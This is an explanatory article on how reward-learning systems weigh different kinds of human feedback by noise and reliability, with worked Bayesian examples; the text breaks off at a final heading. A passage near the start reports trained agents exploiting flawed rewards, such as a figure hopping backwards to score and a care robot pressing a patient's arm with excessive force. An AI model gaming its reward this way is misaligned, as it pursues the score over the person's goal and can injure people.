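# Weighting different kinds of human feedback by their noise and reliability

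## What kinds of feedback do people give, and what does it mean to trust one more than another?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from their behaviour. The person might show the system what to do, choose between two attempts, interrupt a bad one, grade an attempt or explain in words. From this evidence the system estimates a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it meets the person's goal, and then acts to score highly. Each kind of input is a feedback channel with its own errors, so a system that uses several needs a way to decide how much each should count.

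Writing the reward function down directly often goes wrong. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 experts in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to raise a numerical reward) to write one for a simulated creature on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The creature should go without hunger for as many steps as possible, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. 53% of the experts wrote reward functions whose best-scoring behaviour differed significantly from what they intended. They tended to judge how good each single situation was, whereas the learning algorithm adds up rewards over time. For example, if the reward for having drunk is too large, the creature scores highest by staying at the water and drinking.

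Having a language model write the reward function has not removed the difficulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward code and revises it based on the results. One simulated care robot trained this way scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The rewards that came with the benchmarks were exploitable too. A scripted figure earned a high score by hopping while facing backwards instead of walking or crawling normally. Describing the intended reward in more detail doesn't reliably help either. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), a language model given extremely detailed descriptions often produced a reward function no better aligned than the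 one it produced with no description.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a reward function, which a designer writes by hand with particular training situations in mind, as an observation of what the designer wants. On that view, a demonstration or a spoken complaint is another observation of the same hidden preferences.

### One cup of coffee, five channels

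A single household task can illustrate all the kinds of feedback. A robot arm has to carry a mug of coffee across a table, past an open laptop and a person sitting close by. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) and *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) both use versions of this task. A trajectory is one run of the arm, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. For a language model, the counterpart is a whole response.

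Merker and colleagues' version uses four features of a trajectory: its distance from the laptop, its distance from the person, its height above the table and how upright the mug stays. The reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The robot has the features and must infer the weights. When nobody can list the features in advance, engineers can instead train a neural network, called a reward model, to produce the score. Mehta and Losey (2022) train one from scratch for this reason in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

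Researchers often measure how bad an inference is by its regret, the true reward lost by acting on it. If the best trajectory is worth 10 under the person's reward function and the robot picks one worth 7, the regret is 3.

In a demonstration, the person guides the robot's arm by hand along the entire route. This gives the robot an outline of the whole task, but the same route can fit many goals. Hwang and colleagues point out that a curve around the laptop could mean "avoid the laptop", "keep close to the person", both, or only "move in curves". People also have limited attention. Merker and colleagues describe a user whose demonstrations handle the laptop properly but barely account for how close the mug comes to the human.

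Comparisons require less of the person. The robot shows two trajectories, one over the laptop and one around it, and the person picks the better one. Mehta and Losey call this a preference, and also allow rankings of more than two trajectories. However, a choice between only two options gives at most one bit of information, so learning a reward function from comparisons alone often takes thousands of them.

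People give corrections while the robot is working. For example, if a robot arm is heading over a laptop, a person might push it aside, and the push applies only to that part of the motion. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of correction with ten people and a real arm. A standard controller yields to the push and then returns to its original plan. The paper's controller treated the push as evidence about the reward function and replanned the rest of the route, and people needed less force and less time to get the behaviour they wanted.

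A rating scores one trajectory, either with a number, such as the 1 to 10 scale in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), or with just approval or disapproval. Ratings measure the reward less directly than they seem to, because people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) builds this finding into its treatment of this kind of feedback. For example, a clumsy robot's first decent run may well earn more praise than a good robot's ordinary run.

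People can also give feedback in words. "Stay away from the laptop" tells the robot what matters, which it would have to guess from a demonstration. A hurried "Stay away" is less clear, since it could refer to the laptop, the table or the person. Most spoken feedback evaluates or describes rather than giving orders. In a teaching game that 104 pairs of people played for *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 63% of episodes contained evaluation (such as "that was good"), 34% contained description ("mugs near laptops are bad") and only 6% contained instructions.

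Several experiments use a sixth channel, the emergency stop. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) models it as choosing when to halt the robot's planned trajectory. There is no standard list of channels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists seven main classes, including social behaviour, while *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts feedback along nine dimensions.

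### Feedback as a noisy choice

A push, a mark and a sentence are different kinds of feedback, so a system needs a common unit to weigh them against each other. Jeon and colleagues get one by treating every piece of feedback as a choice. The person picked one of the available options, probably because it led to good behaviour.

The choice set is the set of options a person chooses from. In a comparison it is explicit, because the robot displays both trajectories. In a demonstration it is implicit, and researchers usually assume the person could have chosen any trajectory, which can be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts because it is the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheap, larger pack beside it will conclude that the shopper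 likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

A reward function scores trajectories, so grounding turns each option, such as a push or a sentence, into one or more trajectories. For a push, Jeon and colleagues bend the robot's planned path smoothly through the point to which the person moved the arm, keeping both ends fixed. A sentence grounds to every trajectory consistent with it, all equally likely, and its reward is the average of their rewards. A robot that never moves also obeys an instruction to stay away from the laptop, but this reading is less likely because the choice set contains other sentences, and a person who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said so.

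| Channel | What the person does | Assumed choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Guides the arm around the laptop | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | Picks one of two trajectories | Those two | The one picked |
| Correction | Pushes the moving arm aside | Every push possible at that moment | The planned path, bent through the new point |
| Rating (approve or disapprove) | Judges one trajectory | Approve, disapprove | The robot's trajectory if approved; the one the person expected if not |
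| Language | Says "Stay away from the laptop" | Every relevant instruction | All trajectories that fit the words |
| Emergency stop | Halts the arm | Every moment of the planned path | The path up to that moment |

With the options grounded, the model gives each a probability proportional to exp(β × its reward). Written out in full:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here c is the option the person chose, r(c) is the reward of the trajectory it grounds to (or the average reward if it grounds to several), and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. This is a Boltzmann distribution, and with two options it is the Bradley–Terry model. The rationality coefficient β sets how closely choices follow reward, from random choices at β = 0 to choices without error as β grows without limit.

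Suppose the path around the laptop is worth 1 more than the path over it. At β = 0.5 the person picks the better path 62% of the time, and at β = 3 they pick it 95% of the time.

The robot uses the formula in reverse, to infer the reward function from the person's choice. For each candidate reward function, it computes the likelihood, which is the probability that a person would give this feedback if that candidate were the true one. Suppose two candidates start out equally probable. Under one, the laptop matters and the detour is worth 1 more than the direct path; under the other, speed matters and the direct path is worth 1 more. The person picks the detour. How far the robot trusts that choice depends on the β it assumes. The robot's posterior probability (its probability after seeing the feedback) that the laptop matters is 62% if it assumes β = 0.5 and 95% if it assumes β = 3.

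In this model, trusting one channel more than another means giving it a higher β. It makes sense to vary β across channels because picking between two paths is usually easier than steering an arm with seven joints. But Ghosal and colleagues observe that earlier work mostly left β at 1 or used one fixed value for every channel. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, so that one demonstration can count as reliable about the laptop but worthless about the person.

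β is easy to misread as a success rate, which it is not. It has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards: double every reward, halve β, and all the probabilities stay as they were. The size of the choice set matters too. With one path worth 1 more than a single rival, a person at β = 3 finds it 95% of the time. With 99 such rivals, the same person at the same β finds it 17% of the time. A demonstrator who seldom produces the best trajectory may therefore be exactly as "rational", in this sense, as someone who nearly always answers comparisons correctly.

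Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula by assuming that a person settles for good enough, making choices that fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. Many patterns of choice would produce that average, and the exponential one has maximum entropy, meaning it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the average itself. A larger shortfall gives a lower β. This argument supports the formula as a default but does not establish that people choose this way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry assumption limiting, and when a language model supplies the comparisons instead of a person, they leave out the noise and treat every answer as a firm constraint on the reward function.

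### Noise and bias

People make both random and systematic errors, and β describes only the random ones. Losey and colleagues included both in a simulated person who wanted the robot to carry the coffee closer to the table and did not want to change its distance from their body. The person's pushes varied randomly, and on average they moved the robot more towards the person than the ideal push would have.

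The scatter is noise, meaning errors that vary at random and cancel out over many observations. The lean is bias, which goes the same way each time and does not cancel. If, for example, each push misses by about 5 centimetres at random and by a further 2 centimetres towards the body, averaging 100 pushes shrinks the random error to about half a centimetre but leaves the lean at 2 centimetres.

In the simulation, a robot that learned from every aspect of each push at first learned that being close to the person was part of the goal, and the person then had to correct this mistake. The person made corrections during 5.24 timesteps on average, compared with 3.56 for a robot that updated only one feature per push.

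The formula accounts for how widely a person's feedback scatters, but not for whether it leans consistently in one direction. If the feedback does lean, lowering β makes the robot infer less from each push, so it approaches the wrong answer more slowly but still reaches it after enough pushes. Likewise, if the peanut shopper never notices the cheap pack, a hundred shopping trips will only make the robot surer of its mistake. We can therefore distrust a kind of feedback because its answers are scattered or because they lean one way, and more data reduces only the effect of the scatter.

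Researchers set the weights in three main ways. The first, Bayesian weighting, gives each channel its own explicit error model and combines the channels by multiplying their likelihoods, as in *MAVRL* (2026). The second learns each channel's reliability from data. Ghosal and colleagues do this through calibration, asking people for feedback on tasks whose reward function the robot already has. The third, hand-set mixing, doesn't model the errors and combines channels by fixed rules, such as loss weights, a training order or, in the work of Metz and colleagues, an ensemble with one reward model for each kind of feedback.

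## How does each kind of feedback go wrong?

Engineers can set sensible weights only if they know what mistakes to expect from each channel, and what it leaves out.

### Demonstrations

A person who knows exactly what they want may still fail to show it, because they have to act through a robot's body. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to teach a robot arm three tasks in three ways: moving the arm by hand, steering it with a gamepad and steering it with hand gestures. The robot then replayed the 168 demonstrations, almost all at least three times. The table gives the percentage of replays that succeeded.

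| Way of demonstrating | Picking up a peg | Touching a point with a probe | Wrapping a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the arm by hand | 88.0 | 83.0 | 58.1 |
| Gamepad | 99.2 | 80.3 | 53.1 |
| Hand gestures | 92.7 | 72.2 | 48.8 |

Most failures were slips of execution, such as a loose grasp or a badly aligned probe. Few people had misunderstood the task.

The control device can also add errors in a consistent direction. In *Static Is Not Enough* (Zhou, Hou and Baraka, 2026), 25 people steered a robot arm with a virtual-reality (VR) controller, whose movements the robot's hand copies, and with a SpaceMouse, a knob that the user pushes and twists. On two slow tasks, the success rates did not differ significantly. When people tried to flip an object in a pan, 31.2% of attempts succeeded with the VR controller and none with the SpaceMouse, which smooths a sharp flick of the wrist into a steady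 motion. More attempts with the SpaceMouse would not help, since each would be too slow. A robot that assumed SpaceMouse users could have produced any trajectory would probably infer that they like slow, even movement.

Some apparent noise comes from the robot's limited view. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) describes operators who rely on cues missing from the robot's input. Their demonstrations may follow a consistent rule but look inconsistent without those cues. For example, a person might steer the mug left on some runs and right on others to avoid a wet patch that the robot's camera doesn't pick up.

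Practice and equipment also affect how many good demonstrations people give. Research reviewed in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) found that beginners move more slowly, make more errors and give less stable demonstrations than experts. For *DexDirect* (2026), ten people made 481 successful demonstrations by guiding a robot arm directly, compared with 151 and 28 in the same amount of time with two remote-control systems.

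A demonstration can't show a goal the demonstrator can't reach. The people using the SpaceMouse wanted a flip but had no way to show one. Even a perfect demonstration doesn't directly show how much worse the other routes would have been.

### Comparisons

People don't need skill at the controls to pick the better of two finished attempts, but their choices become unreliable when the attempts are about equally good. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions and could mark one as "slightly" or "much" better. Ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. The groups are small (46 and 29 comparisons), so the gap could be chance, but it is in the direction the choice formula predicts.

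These match rates are lower than the chance of a "right" answer, because a mistake on only one of the two occasions breaks the match. If a person picks the answer they generally favour with probability p each time, independently, their two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 58.6% then corresponds to p = 71%, and one of 73.9% to p = 85%.

People agree much more often when the gap is wide. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), two people agreed 95% of the time, on average, about which of two captions suited its picture better. The paper attributes this partly to large differences in quality between the captions. The same β can produce 95% agreement on easy pairs and 59% on close ones, so we can't conclude that the caption judges were more reliable than the chatbot users.

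Comparisons may also introduce bias. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) argues that putting two responses side by side magnifies small and often unimportant differences, such as tone. Choices can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can rank three options that way, so a robot using the formula has to treat the circle as noise. However, the paper tested AI judges, and people may be less prone to these problems.

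A comparison also doesn't show how much better one option is than the other. Someone who picks the path around the laptop gives the same answer whether the other path risks a few drops on the table or a ruined computer. The formula can recover the size of the difference only from people's mistakes, which are more common when the difference is small. If a person never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only the order of the options. Picking one of two paths also doesn't mean that either is acceptable.

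### Corrections

A correction shows that the new path is better than the one the robot had planned, but not that it is the best one. It is also local, and it can change things the person didn't mean to change, as in the pushes that Losey and colleagues simulated.

People also differ in when they choose to step in, and this depends on what they expect of the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm whenever they saw fit. The arm was on course to succeed in 25% of attempts for half of the people and in 75% for the other half.

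People failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's attempts that were going wrong, compared with 2.8% of the good robot's. They also corrected 9.8% of the good robot's attempts that were going right, compared with 2.0% of the poor robot's. The researchers had predicted the opposite in both cases. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

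Some learning methods treat the absence of a correction as approval. They would count about one in nine of the poor robot's failures as a success. People also waited longer to correct the poor robot. On ordinary, efficient routes, they stepped in with about 5% of the route left, compared with about 14% for the good robot. A push that late reveals very little about how the robot should have moved earlier.

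### Ratings

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) measured how expectations affect praise and blame. People online tried to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a green area. After every step, they moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (reward), but the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, one group saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green area, another saw an "alright" dog that took a detour, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted path. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

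The first step of that round was therefore identical for everyone. On average, people gave it +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage of a step:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking step a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected total from the learner's usual behaviour there. Suppose the shortest path is worth 10, the detour 7 and the walk through the green area 2. The detour then has an advantage of +5 for the bad dog and −3 for the good dog. These signs match the experiment, but the formula predicts 0 for the alright dog, which people punished. The difference between the alright and good dogs was not statistically significant.

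If people do rate this way, their scores will drift as the robot learns. Once a good action becomes normal, its advantage falls to zero and the praise stops. A robot that treats praise as a direct measure of reward may then unlearn the action. Timing adds another error because people usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late. The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made between 6 and 24 more decisions by the time the feedback arrived.

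Under good conditions, ratings can be very consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored language-model responses, and the average correlation between any two raters was 0.967. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pair again after a long delay, their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average.

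*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found much less stability in the kind of data developers use for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. The paper examined 683 cases in which the same person had scored two identical or nearly identical exchanges on a 100-point scale. In 19.9% of them, the scores were at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A greeting gives people almost nothing to judge, whereas people comparing two texts side by side can see how similar they are.

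People also use the scale differently from one another. In a second dataset, people scored prompts for harmfulness, and the less consistent half scored them 13.2 points lower on average. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness, so it won't average out. Part of the gap may come from the scale itself, though, because someone who scores every prompt near 100 has little room to contradict themselves.

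When the same people both compare and rate the same items, they tend to agree more in their comparisons. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five art experts used both methods to judge three categories of painting on five qualities. They agreed more when comparing than when rating in at least 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. Ratings are particularly poor at separating items that are close together, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes, although they can be cheaper to collect. If a person gives two routes an 8, the robot treats them as equal, even if the person would always choose the first.

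Ratings and comparisons can also contradict each other. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people scored responses from 1 to 7, sometimes one at a time and sometimes in pairs. The two sets of scores were inconsistent on 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to people attending to different qualities when they see a second response. If so, a system that merges ratings and comparisons into one reward function wrongly assumes that both are noisy measurements of exactly the same thing.

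### Language

People attach different meanings to the same words. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Asking each person the same question twice wouldn't expose the problem, since each may apply their own meaning consistently. If a robot's model of feedback allows only one of these meanings, the other two people would appear biased.

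Wording also affects people's judgements, even when the meaning stays the same. The harmfulness data included prompts that made equivalent requests in different words, and in 16.7% of 281 cases, one person's scores for two such prompts were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version. These people were rating text they had read rather than using language to teach, so the figures are only indirect evidence of how noisy spoken feedback is.

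Instructions in language also leave out a lot. "Stay away from the laptop" doesn't specify a distance or whether the robot should pass closer to the person to obey. A reward function needs a trade-off between the two distances, such as moving 2 centimetres closer to the person to get 5 centimetres farther from the laptop. Few people could state that trade-off, but their choices between routes might reveal it.

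### Equal noise in six simulated channels

The studies of people use different tasks and measures, so it is hard to rank the kinds of feedback. Metz and colleagues compared six kinds under matched conditions by replacing the person with software that knew the true reward. The software generated feedback about simulated robots and cars, mostly on stretches of up to 50 steps, and then added random errors.

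| Simulated channel | Feedback without noise | How noise enters |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A score from 1 to 10 based on the true reward | A random shift in the score, within the scale |
| Comparisons | The stretch with more reward | Random shifts in both rewards; the answer flips if their order changes |
| Demonstrations | A run by an expert agent | Random shifts in the recorded states and actions |
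| Corrections | An expert run from the same starting point, if it earns more | As for comparisons |
| Descriptions | The average reward of a group of similar moments | A random shift in that average |
| Descriptive comparisons | The better of two such groups | As for comparisons |

Metz and colleagues controlled the amount of noise in all six channels with one setting, which they call β. A higher β means more noise, the reverse of the rationality coefficient. They trained reward models on each channel and measured how closely the models' scores tracked the true reward on separate data.

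Ratings and comparisons lost the most agreement with the true reward as the noise increased, and descriptions lost the least. Demonstrations started with lower agreement, and noise changed it little. They started lower because demonstrations and corrections came from the behaviour of expert agents, while the software derived the other kinds of feedback from the true reward.

A reward model's agreement with the true reward poorly predicted how well an agent trained on that model performed. Agents controlling a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with reward models that agreed relatively poorly with the true reward, particularly models trained on demonstrations. Agents controlling a simulated four-legged robot fell short of expert performance even though agreement was high. Moderate noise sometimes improved performance, especially with corrections. One likely reason for the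 mismatch is that agreement is averaged over all kinds of behaviour, while training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour the reward model scores highest.

The ranking of channels may not hold for people, because using the same noise setting for every channel is a modelling choice, and no measurement shows that the same setting produces equally serious mistakes in each. A given setting moves a rating by some fraction of its scale and a demonstration by some fraction of the usual spread in the robot's movements. Metz and colleagues call for studies with people to find realistic noise settings.

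The simulation also leaves out some of the mistakes described above. Its comparisons exclude pairs with nearly equal rewards, which people find hardest to judge. It adds noise to a finished demonstration without running the task again, so a slip doesn't affect what happens next, whereas a person who loses their grip drops the mug. Finally, its descriptions are numbers attached to groups of moments, with no words to misunderstand, so their robustness is weak evidence about descriptions given in language.

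### The same channel with another person or task

Even with realistic noise levels, a single β per channel would not be enough. In the choice formula, a higher β makes success more likely on any given task, so if each way of demonstrating had one fixed β, the same way would be best on every task. In Vanc and colleagues' study, the gamepad beat guiding the arm by hand at picking up pegs but lost to it on the other two tasks. The study had eight participants, so the smaller gaps could be chance, but *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) similarly found that guiding the arm by hand produced the best-performing robots except in tasks that involved contact forces.

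Two studies ranked the same pair of devices in opposite orders. Zhou and colleagues' participants did better with the VR controller than with the SpaceMouse. *Hand2Robot* (Akash, Nag and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on demonstrations by three adults without robotics experience, who showed how to put a cube in a bowl. The robots succeeded 45.6% of the time after SpaceMouse demonstrations, 12.2% after VR demonstrations, and 86.7% after videos of people doing the task with their bare hands. The studies used different robots and tasks, and Zhou and colleagues measured the operators' own successes rather than those of trained robots. Neither study varied the order in which people used the devices.

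Feedback also varies with the person giving it. In Akash and colleagues' study, all three people got similar results with bare hands, but the results with each controller varied widely from person to person. *I3L* (2026) had three operators of differing experience correct a robot that was learning to hang up mugs. In the first round, one operator was in control for 34.6% of the time and the other two for about 16%. A person's background may not predict such differences, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in people's ratings.

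Reliability can also change while the robot learns, because people correct and praise it relative to what they expect. A β estimated when the robot is clumsy may be wrong once it has improved. Engineers could instead estimate a separate β for each combination of channel, person and task, but five channels, ten people and four tasks would already require 200 values, many based on very little data.

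## How does Bayesian inference decide how much each channel counts?

Bayesian inference weights each piece of feedback according to a model of the errors people make in that channel. Engineers supply the model, including its β, and the weights then follow from the rules of probability. An inaccurate error model therefore produces inaccurate weights.

### Two measurements of one number

Suppose a robot has to learn how high above the table a person wants it to carry a mug. The person carefully sets the height at 10 centimetres, and later gives the arm a hurried push that leaves the mug at 4 centimetres. Errors have a standard deviation (their typical size) of 1 centimetre for careful settings and 3 centimetres for hurried pushes. Neither method tends to be too high or too low, and the robot starts with no idea of the right height.

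If the errors follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, the likelihood of a reading x when the person wants height h is proportional to

exp(−(x − h)² / (2σ²))

where σ is the standard deviation. To combine the readings, the robot multiplies their likelihoods at every candidate height. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the most probable height is the one that gives the smallest value of

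(10 − h)² / 2 + (4 − h)² / 18

The sum is smallest where its slope is zero:

(10 − h) + (4 − h) / 9 = 0, so h = (10 + 4/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 9.4

Each reading counts in proportion to 1/σ², the inverse of its variance, a rule called inverse-variance weighting. The careful setting gets 90% of the weight and the push gets 10%, whereas a plain average, which weights them equally, would have put the mug at 7 centimetres. The push still helps a little, reducing the standard deviation of the estimate from 1 centimetre to 0.95. More readings can also make up for noise, since nine hurried pushes together count as much as one careful setting.

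The rationality coefficient β plays the same role as the inverse variance. Suppose the reward for setting the mug at x is −(x − h)². The choice formula then gives each x a probability proportional to exp(−β(x − h)²), which is the same bell curve with β = 1/(2σ²). The careful setting has a β of 0.5 and the push a β of about 0.056, again a ratio of nine to one.

### Combining any mix of feedback

Most feedback is a choice and not a reading on a scale, but the robot can combine choices in the same way. Jeon and colleagues multiply the likelihoods of everything the person has done:

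P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × P(c₂ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r)

Here cᵢ is one piece of feedback and r is a candidate reward function. Each factor is the choice formula with its own choice set and βᵢ, so the same product can include a push, a comparison and a sentence, each with a different reliability. The robot computes the product for every candidate, multiplies it by the candidate's prior (its probability before any feedback) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

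Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the observations are independent given the reward function, meaning that once the reward function is known, one answer doesn't help predict the next. Two comparisons can still agree because the person cares about the laptop. But if they agree because the person remembered the first answer and repeated it, the assumption fails and the robot counts the same evidence twice.

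The product also leaves out the person's choice of channel. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches the robot off has chosen not to push it or speak to it, which is also evidence of what they want. They call the choice of channel the meta-choice and model it with the same formula, using the available channels as the choice set.

### One correction against four comparisons

Suppose two candidate reward functions start out equally probable. Under A the laptop matters, and under B speed matters. The person pushes the arm off its direct path and around the laptop, which favours A. In four later comparisons, the person picks the faster path every time, which favours B. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat the push as a choice between the planned path and the corrected one. In each of the five choices, one path is worth 1 more than the other under A and 1 less under B.

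The likelihood of the push is e^β / (e^β + 1) if A is true and 1 / (e^β + 1) if B is true. The ratio of these likelihoods is e^β, so the push multiplies the odds of A by e^β. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are easier to work with because they turn multiplication into addition. Each answer adds its β to the log-odds if it favours A and subtracts it if it favours B. Log-odds of 0 mean that A and B are equally probable, and positive log-odds favour A.

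Suppose the correction has a β of 3 and each comparison a β of 0.5. The correction adds 3 and the four comparisons subtract 2, leaving log-odds of 1. This gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the engineers had left every β at 1, the log-odds would have been 1 − 4 = −3, and A's probability would have been 5%. The table shows the results for other values.

| β of the correction | β of each comparison | Log-odds of A | Probability of A |
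|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 5% |
| 6 | 1 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 88% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 50% |

With only the comparisons, the robot would favour B whatever their β was, and β would change only its confidence. With two channels, the ratio of the βs can change which candidate wins. A wins whenever the correction's β is more than four times each comparison's β. Doubling or halving both values makes the robot more or less confident but doesn't change the winner.

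A single channel's β can change which candidate is more probable when the candidates agree on which option is better but disagree on how much better it is. Suppose the detour is worth 3 more than the direct path under A but only 0.5 more under B, and a person picks it in 8 out of 10 comparisons. At β = 1, A predicts that the person will pick the detour 95% of the time and B predicts 62%. Two misses are more than A predicts, so the probability of A falls to 32%. At β = 0.4, A predicts 77% and B predicts 55%, and the probability of A rises to 79%. The value of β determines whether the robot attributes the two misses mainly to a careless person or to a small difference between the paths.

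Some systems trust every channel completely. Jeon and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from the table. They start with 1,371 candidate settings of the three weights and rule out any that conflicts with a piece of feedback. After a hand-written reward function, one improved path and one comparison, all the remaining candidates lead to the right behaviour in the two training scenes and two separate test scenes. Ruling out candidates this way is the same as using the choice formula with an infinite β, and it works here because the simulated feedback contains no mistakes. In the mug example, the correction would rule out B and the comparisons would rule out A, so the robot would have no candidates left.

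### An error model for each channel

The product needs a likelihood for every channel, and the choice formula can take several forms.

For demonstrations, the simplest version treats the whole trajectory as one choice among all possible trajectories. A robot arm has far too many trajectories to add up, so engineers have to approximate the sum. *MAVRL*, which also has a neural-network version of the whole calculation, treats a demonstration as a series of choices between actions:

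P(demonstration | r) = the product, over all its steps, of exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person could still earn after taking action a in situation s, if every later action were the best one. The sum runs over the actions b available at that moment. If the person's hand slips, this version scores the recovery from wherever the slip left the arm. However, a 50-step demonstration now supplies 50 factors. If each step raises a candidate's log-odds by 0.1, the whole demonstration raises them by 5, enough to take the candidate from 50% to 99%. A β that suits whole trajectories may therefore be badly wrong for single actions.

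Comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, the two-option version of the choice formula. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2022) extends it to allow the answer "about equal" by adding a threshold, δ, for the smallest difference a person notices. With β and δ both at 1, the model predicts that people will answer "about equal" 46% of the time when the options are worth the same and 10% of the time when one is worth 3 more. An "about equal" answer is useful evidence because it counts against every reward function that gives the two options very different values.

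People can also rank several options. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. In simulations, the robot learned as much from a ranking of three options as from a choice of the best of five.

A correction is a choice among all the pushes the person could have made. Since nobody can list them all, Mehta and Losey sample nearby alternatives by adding smooth random bends to the corrected stretch of path. They then use Bradley–Terry comparisons to train the reward model to score the person's version above each alternative and above the stretch the robot had planned. They reason that someone who wanted a mug slightly higher would have pushed it slightly higher. This assumes that the push was better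 than the nearby alternatives as well as the original plan, so if a person tends to push too far, the robot will learn that the extra distance was deliberate.

Ratings need a different formula because a mark out of 10 is not a choice between trajectories. *MAVRL* uses an ordered-logit model, which assumes that the person forms a noisy impression of a trajectory's reward and reports the band it falls into. Cutpoints mark the edges of the bands:

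P(grade k) = F(upper cutpoint − reward) − F(lower cutpoint − reward)

F(x) is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Suppose a person grades runs as poor, fair or good, with cutpoints at 4 and 7. A run worth 6 has a 12% chance of "poor", a 61% chance of "fair" and a 27% chance of "good". Grades can cover ranges of different widths, and a generous person has lower cutpoints than a strict one. The model can therefore correct for a constant bias in how someone uses the scale, if the robot knows or can learn that person's cutpoints.

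Fixed cutpoints can't account for people who expect more of the robot as it improves. For approval and disapproval, Jeon and colleagues compare the robot's run with the one the person expected:

P(approve) = exp(β · r(run)) / (exp(β · r(run)) + exp(β · r(expected run)))

At β = 1, a run worth 7 earns approval 99% of the time from someone who expected a run worth 2, and 5% of the time from someone who expected a run worth 10. But the robot can't observe what the person expected, so it has to guess in order to use this formula.

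For an emergency stop, *MAVRL* models when the person loses patience. The chance of a stop at each step is 1 − exp(−λ × loss), where the loss is the reward the robot has missed so far by not taking the best actions, and λ is higher for less patient people. Older mistakes can count for less. With λ = 0.5, a loss of 1 gives a 39% chance of a stop at that step and a loss of 4 gives an 86% chance. Each step without a stop is also evidence, though it is weak if the person is patient.

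### Literal and pragmatic readings of language

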